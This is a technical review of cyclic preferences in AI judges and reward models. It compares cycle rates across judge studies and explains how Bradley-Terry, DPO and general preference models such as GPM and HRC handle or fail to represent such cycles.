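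The order of the responses may have raised the cycle rates further. Jahan and colleagues write the three pairs as A and B, B and C, and C and A. With this arrangement, a judge that always picks the first response forms a cycle every time. They don't describe reversing the pairs for this test. In a separate accuracy test, reversing the answers changed GPT-4o's accuracy by half a percentage point and lowered the accuracy of the other two judges, which had more cycles, by about two points.

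Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models judge summaries of news articles from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings. They used 30 articles with eight summaries each and asked about one criterion at a time: coherence, consistency with the article, fluency or relevance. They asked each judge every question three times. The overall rate of cyclic triples ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%.

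They stress that this average conceals inconsistency on individual articles. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of articles had at least one cycle for coherence, and up to 67% did for fluency. But each article's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate of cycles can affect many articles. Llama-3.1-70B had cycles in 0.8% of triples, an average of 0.45 per article. If those cycles were scattered at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one, and the actual figure was 33%. A single odd verdict can also create several cycles. If a judge ranks all eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one verdict creates six cycles.

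Mistral-Small better illustrates a problem that the average hides. It averaged 2.3 cycles per article on coherence, yet half of the articles had none. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20, so Mistral-Small had essentially no ranking of those summaries. Gupta and Kumar describe such concentrations as more than random noise, although elsewhere they call the violations sparse noise. An article whose summaries are hard to tell apart could produce such a concentration even if the model had no underlying cyclic preferences.

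Brocai and Becker found strict cycles in 0.0% of triples, rounded to the nearest 0.1%. They tested six small and medium-sized models from the GPT-5.4, Ministral and Gemma families on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human grades. They showed every pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. Between 4% and 29% of triples violated transitivity, always because of a tie. In most of these, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred one of A and C to the other. They also cite 2026 work by Wang and colleagues in which ties accounted for 85% to 90% of transitivity violations.

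| Study | Judges | Material | Strict cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Responses to instructions | 0.25–2.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | 4.7–15.3%, probably of testable triples only |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, including GPT-4o-mini | Summaries, one criterion at a time | 0.8–4.1% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six models, including GPT-5.4-mini | School texts and student essays | 0.0% |

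The differences in this table come at least partly from the methods. Brocai and Becker's rule turns an uncertain comparison into a tie, which removes it from any strict cycle. They also used human-written texts that varied widely in quality, so a rate of zero can't be assumed to apply to several responses from one language model. Comparisons of such responses matter most for training, and SAGE's hard version imitates them.

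All thirteen AI judges in the main SAGE comparison did worse on the hard version. Their TOV ranged from 4.1 for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 8.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. As with the students, most of this came from verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. Subtracting the changes that these order disagreements require leaves between 0.2 and 0.9 per question, compared with 1.5 for the students. These lower numbers do not show that an AI judge is more transitive than a person, because each AI judge is a single model and the students were a group of 20.

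Feng and colleagues say that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 fail to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That figure also measures inconsistency when the order of the responses changes, not cycles. It matches Gemini-2.5-Pro's IPI of 0.250, but GPT-5-Chat's was 0.436.

### Do cycles identify poor judges?

If the correct answers form a ranking, a judge with many cycles must be making mistakes. Feng and colleagues use this argument to show that TOV sets a lower limit on a judge's errors. They also found that judges with higher TOV made more errors on 599 questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the thirteen judges. But the correlation for IPI was 0.89, so TOV predicted errors no better than IPI, which measures how often a judge's verdict changes when the order of the responses is swapped.

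Brocai and Becker argue that researchers give measures of inconsistency too much weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two texts have nearly equal rewards, the two possible verdicts are about equally likely, so a reversal is weak evidence against the judge and has little effect on the final ranking. A wrong verdict on two texts with very different rewards is much stronger evidence of a problem. Inconsistency measures count every pair equally, but most inconsistency occurs on close pairs, where it matters least.

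One study compared several measures of each judge with its accuracy, meaning how well it reproduced the human ranking of the texts. Six judges and two collections of texts gave 12 results. Non-transitivity had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.17). Consistency on pairs that people rated far apart had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, which was significant.

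A correlation of −0.61 is not small, and 12 results are too few to rule out a real relationship. No judge had any strict cycles, so they could not have predicted anything in this experiment. The finding is therefore that violations caused by ties are a poor guide for choosing between judges. For example, on the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and 27% of its triples violated transitivity, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers'. GPT-5.4-nano had violations in about 11% of triples, and its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

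On long answers, GPT-4o matched the human preference 69.4% of the time and Gemini-2.5-flash 68.3%, although Gemini's violation rate was more than three times as high. Jahan and colleagues also scored the answers on nine attributes, including completeness, coherence and factuality, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences. The regression gives each attribute a fixed weight, so it cannot represent a cycle unless it includes a constant preference for one position. It predicted human preferences 68.3% of the time, about as well as the AI judges, which sometimes form cycles.

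### Separate scores and written reasoning

A judge that scores each response once, instead of comparing pairs, cannot produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting scores into comparisons might introduce new forms of non-transitivity, but this could happen only if a response's score changed from one comparison to the next.

However, a model's scores often disagree with its own pairwise verdicts. Feng and colleagues found that for GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent model, the two agreed on 78% of the easy pairs and 42% of the hard ones. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the figures were 69% and 33%. Equal scores may account for some of the disagreement, since answers of similar quality often receive the same score. Even so, a developer who switches to scoring to get rid of cycles will also change many verdicts that were not part of one.

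Separate scores can also be imprecise, so the absence of cycles doesn't mean the scores are right. Gupta and Kumar had the same four judges score summaries from 1 to 5, and calculated how wide a range around each score had to be to include the human score at least 90% of the time. For relevance, the range covered about three of the five possible scores. For fluency, it covered nearly all of them, so a judge's score gave almost no information about the human score.

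With the three closely matched models, Xu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning made it less sensitive to the order of the responses. The number of instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order changed rose from 217 to 301. But strict cycles also rose, from 23 to 47, and all but one of the 47 occurred on instructions where at least one verdict had changed with the order. Reasoning may have made the judge more confident in each separate verdict. If it strongly favoured one response in one order and the other response in the reverse order, the average would be close to 50%, and a tiny difference would decide the winner. When the judge could also declare ties, the number of non-transitive cases rose to 92.

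By contrast, Feng and colleagues later tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning, and found that IPI and TOV improved as it reasoned more. This is compatible with the GPT-4-Turbo result, because TOV mostly reflects order disagreements, which written reasoning also reduced for GPT-4-Turbo. Neither study shows that reasoning reduces strict cycles.

### Do attribute tradeoffs cause these cycles?

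A few of these experiments bear on whether attribute tradeoffs cause cycles, though none tests this directly.

Feng and colleagues suspected that AI judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call situational preference. To prevent this, they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair. IPI, which measures how often the judge's preference changes when the two answers are swapped, fell by 16.1%. TOV, which also counts other contradictions such as cycles, fell by 11.0%. They take this as evidence that shifting criteria cause much of the inconsistency. However, order disagreements make up nearly all of TOV, so TOV should have fallen by more than 11% if the other contradictions had also declined. The fixed criteria helped the judge give the same answer in both orders, but there is no sign that they reduced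 cycles.

Fixed criteria would not necessarily prevent cycles, since a judge who prefers whichever response is better on more attributes can form one while using the same list every time. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction, and it formed 23 strict cycles with the checklist and 23 without it.

The SummEval results count somewhat against tradeoffs as the main cause of cycles. Gupta and Kumar asked about one criterion at a time, which should have prevented judges from trading coherence against relevance. Cycles still appeared at rates similar to those in other studies. The evidence is not decisive, because coherence may itself have several parts and because Gupta and Kumar did not also ask the same judges for an overall preference. Asking the same judges both kinds of question would show whether judging several attributes at once adds cycles.

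Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine attributes and recorded which judges formed cycles, which is most of the data a better test would need. If tradeoffs cause the cycles, they should be concentrated among answers whose strengths rotate, as in the compound interest example, and should run in the direction that a particular way of comparing attributes predicts. Near-ties would produce cycles in both directions, wherever the answers were close in quality. They report the attribute scores and the cycle rates separately and do not check whether one predicts the other.

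## What does a scalar reward model learn from a cycle?

A developer can fit a scalar reward model to a cycle, whatever caused it. Fitting means choosing the rewards that give the raters' choices the highest probability. This is equivalent to minimising a loss that, for each comparison, is −ln of the probability the model gives to the response the rater chose.

### The even cycle

In the even cycle, each response beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that knew the true rates would have a loss of

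−(2/3 · ln 2/3 + 1/3 · ln 1/3) ≈ 0.637

No set of rewards predicts the comparisons better than equal rewards. Raising A's reward improves the prediction for A versus B, but it worsens the prediction for C versus A by slightly more.

The fitted model is therefore no better than one that has seen no data. Its rewards are also the same as if raters found the three responses equally good and flipped a coin each time, so no one can tell a strong cycle from indifference by looking at the rewards alone.

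### The uneven cycle

A scalar reward model trained on the uneven cycle learns a different reward for each response. These rewards are misleading because they imply a ranking, while the raters' preferences form a cycle. If raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
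| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The model ranks the responses A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majority preferences. The ranking A, B, C would contradict only one and agree with 63% of the individual choices, compared with 57% for the model's ranking.

The fit comes out this way because it depends on total wins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. With balanced data, A wins 65% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 35%, so the rewards must put them in that order. A ranks first because its lopsided win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C.

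The scalar model's average loss is 0.652, compared with 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50% and 0.557 for one that predicts the true rates. The scalar model closes 30% of the gap between the other two.

### How the choice of pairs changes the reward

Suppose raters have the same preferences but nobody compares A with B. The model is trained only on comparisons in which B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. It fits both rates exactly, with rewards of about 0.41 for B, 0 for C and −0.41 for A. Response A, which previously ranked first, now ranks last. The model predicts that B would beat A 69% of the time, but raters would choose A over B 90% of the time.

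| Pairs that raters compare | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| All three, equally often | A, C, B |
| All except A and B | B, C, A |
| All except B and C | C, A, B |
| All except C and A | A, B, C |

In the last three rows, the model fits its data perfectly, so the problem does not show up in its loss. A comes last even if raters sometimes compare A with B, as long as they do so less than a quarter as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

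Munos and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly, its rewards depend on how often each response appears in the data. Suppose a developer draws pairs at random from a language model that produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The even cycle then gives unequal rewards. C gets about 0.17, A gets 0 and B gets −0.17, because C usually beats A, the response it meets most often.

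When developers collect new comparisons after each round of training, the reward model can change even if no rater's preferences do. If training makes A more common, the next reward model will favour C. Munos and colleagues argue that such shifts force developers to relearn the reward model at every round. If the preferences did follow the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of pairs would affect only how quickly the rewards became accurate, as long as the comparisons linked all the responses.

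### What the policy learns

A policy trained on these rewards exaggerates their differences. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref, the best policy gives a response y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the policy based on the balanced fit to the uneven cycle produces A about 98% of the time, even though raters choose C over A 60% of the time. If the data contain no comparisons of A with B, the policy produces B about 98% of the time, even though raters choose A over B 90% of the time.

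In the even cycle, equal rewards leave the policy unchanged, but rewards fitted to real data are never exactly equal. With 100 comparisons of each pair, chance typically separates two of the rewards by about 0.15. At β = 0.1, that difference makes one response more than four times as likely as the other.

A tiny imbalance among the raters has a similar effect. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of raters, each with a firm preference on one pair of responses and no opinion on the other two pairs. When the groups are equal in size, their combined preferences form the even cycle. If one group is slightly smaller, one response gets the highest reward, and a policy trained without a penalty produces only that response. If the same group is slightly larger, the policy switches entirely to a different response.

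Raheja and Pochhi call this concentration on one response preference collapse and warn that it ignores minority preferences. In a cycle, it also ignores a majority preference, because every response loses to one of the others.

### Direct preference optimization

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

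r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels:

P(A beats B) = σ(β · ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

DPO then adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Each response still has a single number, which depends on how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting policy did. Like rewards, these numbers cannot form a cycle. If the policy can take any probabilities, DPO with the same β and starting policy, trained on the balanced uneven cycle, produces A 98% of the time, as the two-step method does. The result also depends on which pairs raters compare, in the same way as it does for the two-step method.

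Raheja and Pochhi distinguish two approximations in standard RLHF. The first replaces pairwise preferences with a reward for each response, and the second relies on the reward model to grade responses unlike those in its training data. DPO avoids the second but still makes the first.

Changing the loss does not necessarily help. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, but it still compares one number per response. On the balanced uneven cycle, those numbers are proportional to each response's average win rate minus 50%, so the order is again A, C, B. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers have paid relatively little attention to how much the failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption limits DPO.

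### When is a Bradley-Terry model exactly right?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons and ask when any reward could reproduce them. They show that each response must have a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data,

odds that A beats B = h(A) / h(B)

The reward is then ln h. Under this model, the odds around any loop must multiply to 1, because each h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. In the even cycle, the odds are 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to 8. In the uneven cycle, they are 9, 1.5 and 1.5, which multiply to about 20.

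This condition is stricter than transitivity. Bob's adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. Her preferences contain no cycle, but her odds around the loop multiply to about 35. A Bradley-Terry model would still rank her three options correctly but would get the percentages wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to how developers build a dataset. If, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution and the losing response comes independently from another, a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. A developer can arrange this by taking every winner from a good language model and every loser from a bad one. The condition holds because of how the dataset was built, so a good fit to such data is no evidence that people's preferences are free of cycles. The researchers warn that the independence assumption fails badly when, for example,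 someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one.

When the condition fails, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, totaled over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Leaving out the pair A and B changed the order so much because error on a pair with no weight doesn't add to the loss. For balanced data, the remaining distance is 0.057 for the even cycle and 0.095 for the uneven one.

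Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two sets of simulated preferences among 16 items. The first set followed a Bradley-Terry model. The second did not, but the same model was its closest Bradley-Terry approximation. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the rewards learned from both sets approached those of this model. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second, whose preferences no Bradley-Terry model could match exactly.

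### Separating the transitive part from the cyclic part

A table of win rates can be partly cyclic. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a way to split pairwise comparisons into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part. For Bradley-Terry models, the natural scale for this split is log-odds, because the model predicts that the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference between their rewards.

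With three responses and equal numbers of comparisons, the cyclic part of each comparison is the average of the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. The rest of each comparison's log-odds is the transitive part. This works because differences between rewards add up to zero around a loop, so they contribute nothing to the average.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even cycle, log-odds | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
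| Cyclic part | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Transitive part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven cycle, log-odds | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Cyclic part | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transitive part | 1.19 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The even cycle has no transitive part, so a scalar reward can't capture any of it. In the uneven cycle, the transitive part accounts for 42% of the sum of squares and the cyclic part for 58%. The transitive part corresponds to rewards of 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B, which match the fitted order.

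Those rewards are larger than the fitted 0.42 because the Bradley-Terry fit minimises a different error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the fit and the transitive part are nearly the same when all the win rates are close to 50%, but 90% is far from that. A scalar reward captures 42% of the uneven cycle when measured by squared log-odds, or 30% when measured by the improvement in loss. General preference models are designed to represent the rest as well.

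Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive, if the transitive part is strong enough to decide every pair. Bob's adviser, for example, has a cyclic part of 1.18, which is larger than in the uneven cycle, but none of her majority choices contradicts her ranking.

### The case for smoothing cycles away

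Discarding the cyclic part is an advantage if it is mostly error. A rater with a fixed ranking who answers wrongly one time in ten will produce some cycles, and a model that reproduced them would be learning her mistakes. Scalar rewards fitted to all her answers converge on the correct order.

The benefit of leaving out the cyclic part grows with the number of responses. Ten responses have 45 win rates, which a scalar model describes with nine independent reward differences. The other 36 numbers describe the cyclic part. With only a few comparisons per pair, estimates of those 36 numbers would be mostly noise. Singh and Davidov note that analysts in other fields often remove the cyclic part deliberately, by replacing inconsistent comparisons with a similar, consistent set.

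Some evidence also suggests that the cyclic part is small in practice. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs among 32 language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, whereas noise alone would have produced about 2.5%. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the evidence for it weakened (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side. After a rough correction for noise, the best scalar model lost about 0.0009 per comparison, about a sixtieth of what it loses on the even cycle.

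For ranking whole models, that loss hardly matters. Xing's data are weaker evidence about reward models, which have to compare responses to the same prompt, because the data pool many prompts and voters. Pooling can create cycles, but it can also hide them, for example when two prompts have opposite cycles that cancel out. The low rates of strict cycles among AI judges are more relevant and also support the defence, though much of that evidence comes from older models or from comparisons between texts that differ greatly in quality.

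A weakness of the defence is that smoothing removes errors safely only if they are about equally common on every pair. Xing gives an example in which A is truly best, B second and C worst, but raters find some differences harder to notice than others. In one version, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. Every majority is correct and there is no cycle, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first because B's advantage over C is so easy to see that B wins more comparisons in total than A.

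The defence's assumption holds in this case, because the cyclic part comes entirely from limited attention, yet discarding that part gives the wrong answer. The same pattern could easily arise with language model responses. B and C might contain a subtle factual error that A avoids and many raters miss, while C is so badly written that almost everyone prefers B to it. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the developer more certain that B is best.

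## How does a general preference model represent a cycle?

General preference models can represent the cycles that a scalar reward model cannot. The most direct kind takes the prompt and both responses as input and predicts which response a rater would choose. Its prediction for C and A does not have to follow from its predictions for the other two pairs, so it can fit the even cycle, the uneven cycle or any other set of win rates.

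*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build such a pairwise model. One joins the prompt and the two responses into a single text and trains a language model to classify it. Munos and colleagues instead wrote an instruction addressed to an expert summary rater and trained a model to answer 1 or 2.

Pairwise models can have the same position bias as AI judges. A language model processes text from left to right, so the first response affects how it processes the second, but not the reverse. Developers shuffle the order during training, but according to Zhang and colleagues the output remains highly asymmetric. Running the model in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes the asymmetry but doubles the computation.

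The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of responses. A hundred responses require 4,950 pairwise comparisons, whereas a scalar reward model scores each response once.

### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues designed their model, GPM, to represent cycles while reading each response only once. A language model reads the prompt with one response, and a small added layer turns the result into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version the list has two numbers, so response A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and response B has (b₁, b₂). GPM combines them into a score for the pair:

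s(A, B) = λ · (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

The probability that A beats B is σ(s(A, B)), where the score s(A, B) replaces the difference in rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score, so the probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to 1, and the order of the responses makes no difference. Scoring all 4,950 pairs of a hundred responses takes a hundred runs of the language model, followed by simple arithmetic.

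GPM computes the scale λ, a nonnegative number, from the prompt alone. λ sets how decisive the preferences are. GPM rescales every vector to length 1, so without λ the score could never exceed 1, and no response could beat another more than 73% of the time. In training, Zhang and colleagues also divide every score by 0.1, which has the same effect as making λ ten times larger. The examples below include this factor of ten in λ.

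Larger versions of GPM give each response four, six or eight numbers. Each pair of numbers is a position in a separate plane with its own scale, and the model adds the scores from all the planes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes could capture different aspects of a response, such as helpfulness or style, and that the scales adjust how much each aspect counts for a given prompt. Their experiments measure how accurately the model predicts preferences but don't test what each plane represents.

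### The even cycle on a circle

If the vectors for A and B have length 1, a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. A therefore beats B whenever B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. GPM can represent the even cycle by placing the three responses 120 degrees apart.

| Response | Direction | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
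| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are each 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87. With a scale of 0.8, each score is 0.8 × 0.87, or about 0.69, which gives a win rate of two thirds. The model can represent this cycle because three equal steps around a circle lead back to the start, whereas moving down a line of rewards never leads back to the top.

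The uneven cycle needs a second plane. When three vectors of length 1 form a cycle in one plane, each log-odds value must be smaller than the sum of the other two. In the uneven cycle, A's log-odds against B are 2.20, while the other two add up to only 0.81. With two planes, GPM can place A and B entirely in the first plane and C mostly in the second, leaving C with a component of length about 0.185 in the first. If the three directions in the first plane are again 120 degrees apart and the scale is 2.54, the scores are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, as required. The rest of C's vector doesn't affect the scores, because A and B have no component in the second plane.

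Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of this kind can represent any set of scores among K responses if each vector has 2K numbers. Their proof gives every response its own coordinate and stores its scores against all the others, so the vectors work like a lookup table. The result does not mean that vectors with eight numbers can represent every pattern among a hundred responses.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. If GPM gives each response the vector (r, 1) and does not rescale it, then

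a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ = r(A) · 1 − 1 · r(B) = r(A) − r(B)

A general preference model (GPM) whose vectors have length 1 and lie in a single plane can approximate a reward model if all the responses fall within a narrow arc. The sine of the angle between two responses is then nearly equal to the angle itself, so their positions along the arc act like rewards.

### Blades and chests

The mathematics is older than language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* traces scores of this form to a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory that allows cycles. A closer predecessor is the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016 for predicting who wins a match. Each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence. In the version closest to GPM, player a's score against player b is

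blade(a) · chest(b) − blade(b) · chest(a)

A player does well if her attack vector (the blade) suits her opponent's defence vector (the chest) better than his attack suits her defence. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that joining each player's two vectors into one and applying a fixed matrix gives the same score. If the blade and chest are single numbers, the formula is exactly GPM's, with the blade as the first number and the chest as the second. The main difference is that GPM computes its vectors from text, so it can score responses that nobody has compared.

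Models of this kind are harder to fit than the Bradley-Terry model. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that if a model computes win rates from one vector per option and can represent a cycle, its log-likelihood cannot be concave. Without concavity, an algorithm that keeps improving the fit is not guaranteed to reach the best one.

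Cycles rule out a concave log-likelihood. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than 50% of the time. Averaging the three comparisons puts the average of the three vectors on both sides, and an option compared with itself wins 50% of the time. But if the log-likelihood were concave, the win rate at the average would have to be at least the geometric mean of the three original win rates, which is above 50%.

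This is a disadvantage when an analyst fits one number per player to a table of results. It matters less for language models, because the log-likelihood of a neural network reward model is not concave in its parameters either.

Makhijani and Ugander propose an alternative that uses May's counting rule but adds random noise to the difference on each attribute. With three attributes, this model can match any win rates among three options.

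### A test on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPM learns cycles in practice. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when different pairs are compared on different attributes. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty.

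Such loops are easy to find. In that example, ranking the responses by honesty alone gives C, A, B, so a loop forms if helpfulness reverses just one comparison, putting B, the least honest response, ahead of C, the most honest. This can happen without any rater holding a cyclic preference.

The researchers made four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each leaving out one of the four attributes. They trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it, a small open-weight language model.

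| Attributes in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A ranking can agree with two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so a scalar model can reach 66.7% accuracy on cyclic preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' results, three of the four Bradley-Terry models came within about five points of that limit, and the fourth, at 50%, did no better than guessing. Their statement that any Bradley-Terry model behaves like a random guess on cyclic preferences seems to fit only the fourth model.

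GPM's perfect scores show that it can store cycles, but not that it can predict a cycle among responses it has never seen. The researchers tested the models on the training dataset with different comparison pairs, and they do not explain how they divided the pairs. They also trained for 50 passes through a few hundred instances, which a model with two billion parameters could easily have memorised.

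### Does a better benchmark score mean the data contain cycles?

GPM also did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses in chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on about 80,000 preference pairs.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM, lowest of four sizes | GPM, highest of four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 74.85% | 80.33% | 82.29% |
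| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.56% | 91.37% | 91.90% |

This improvement is not evidence of cycles. RewardBench compares a chosen response with a rejected one, and a scalar model can get every such comparison right by giving the chosen response a higher reward. GPM's advantage must therefore come from something other than representing cycles in the test. Its longer vectors may make it easier to learn which response is better, or differences in how the researchers set up the two models may have helped.

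The gain with the larger base model is also small compared with the effect of design choices. Zhang and colleagues tested GPM with and without the prompt-dependent scales and the rescaling to length 1. Across 16 versions built on the larger model, the average score ranged from 90.18% to 91.90%, and three versions did worse than the Bradley-Terry model. On the smaller model, every version tested beat Bradley-Terry by more than five points, so that gain does not depend on one particular design.

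An equal score would not show that cycles are absent, either. Duan and colleagues give a toy example with eight pairs of players and several loops. A model that assumes a ranking predicts the wrong winner for two of the eight pairs, but its accuracy is still 64.6% instead of 66.7%, because the players in those two pairs rarely play each other. To find out whether representing cycles helps, a researcher would need raters' separate judgements of all three pairs in sets of three responses that neither model saw in training.

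### Adding a scalar reward

Suppose a fourth response to the question about compound interest, D, is accurate, complete and clear enough to beat A, B and C. GPM cannot represent all three wins with a single plane if A, B and C form the even cycle. Their vectors point in three evenly spaced directions, so they add up to zero. D's scores against them must then add up to zero too, whatever vector D has. If D beats one of them, it must lose to another.

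A model with one plane cannot represent a response D that beats every response in a cycle. *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (2021) proves that in such a model, the responses that any given response beats always form a ranking. On the circle, D beats only responses in the half-turn anticlockwise from it, and responses within a half-turn cannot form a cycle.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes to solve this with the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, which adds a scalar reward to GPM's score:

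s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + GPM's score for A against B

If the GPM part of the score represents the even cycle with a scale of 0.8, it can't shift a score by more than 0.8. If D's reward is 2 points higher than the others', D scores at least 1.2 against each of them and wins at least 77% of the time. A, B and C have equal rewards, so their cycle is unchanged. Makhijani and Ugander's version of the blade-chest model already included such a scalar term.

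A second plane would also solve the problem. A, B and C can form their cycle in the first plane and all point the same way in the second, where D is at a right angle to them and beats all three. The HRC paper gives this construction, but it also claims as a theorem that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with a response that beats every member.

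The proof does not fully support that claim. It uses a cycle whose vectors are identical in every plane, so all the planes but one are redundant. GPM could represent the same cycle in a single plane and use another for the winning response.

Suppose five responses form a loop in which each beats the next two by the same margin. A model with two planes needs all four dimensions to match the exact win rates, and the five vectors then add up to zero, so no sixth response can beat them all. If the model only has to get the winners right, one plane is enough for the loop, and the second can be used to represent a sixth response that beats the other five.

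A GPM with one more plane can therefore represent everything that HRC can. The scalar reward is equivalent to a plane in which a response with reward r has the vector (r, 1). HRC restricts this plane so that it can represent only a ranking, which should make a clear overall winner easier to learn.

HRC's "cyclic" term also helps to rank responses, as the researchers acknowledge, so the two parts of HRC do not correspond exactly to the transitive and cyclic parts of the preferences. They would do so only if the vectors in the cyclic term averaged zero. In a version with one plane, the researchers found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, compared with 1 if all the vectors were identical.

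### How well does the hybrid model predict preferences?

The researchers first tested HRC on data constructed from UltraFeedback. Three responses to each prompt formed a cycle, as in the earlier test, and a fourth beat all of them on the chosen attributes. During training, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to pick the fourth response, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC learned to pick the fourth response faster than a GPM with two planes and finished with higher accuracy.

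A GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycle, as expected from its geometry. It can get at most five of the six comparisons right for each prompt, the same as a scalar model. The two-plane GPM can represent the whole pattern, so HRC's advantage over it is that HRC learns the pattern more easily. The test's design also favours HRC, because the data consist entirely of the pattern that motivated HRC.

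RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, asks a model to pick the best of four responses. The researchers trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and report these averages:

| Model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, one plane | 57.63% | 70.95% |
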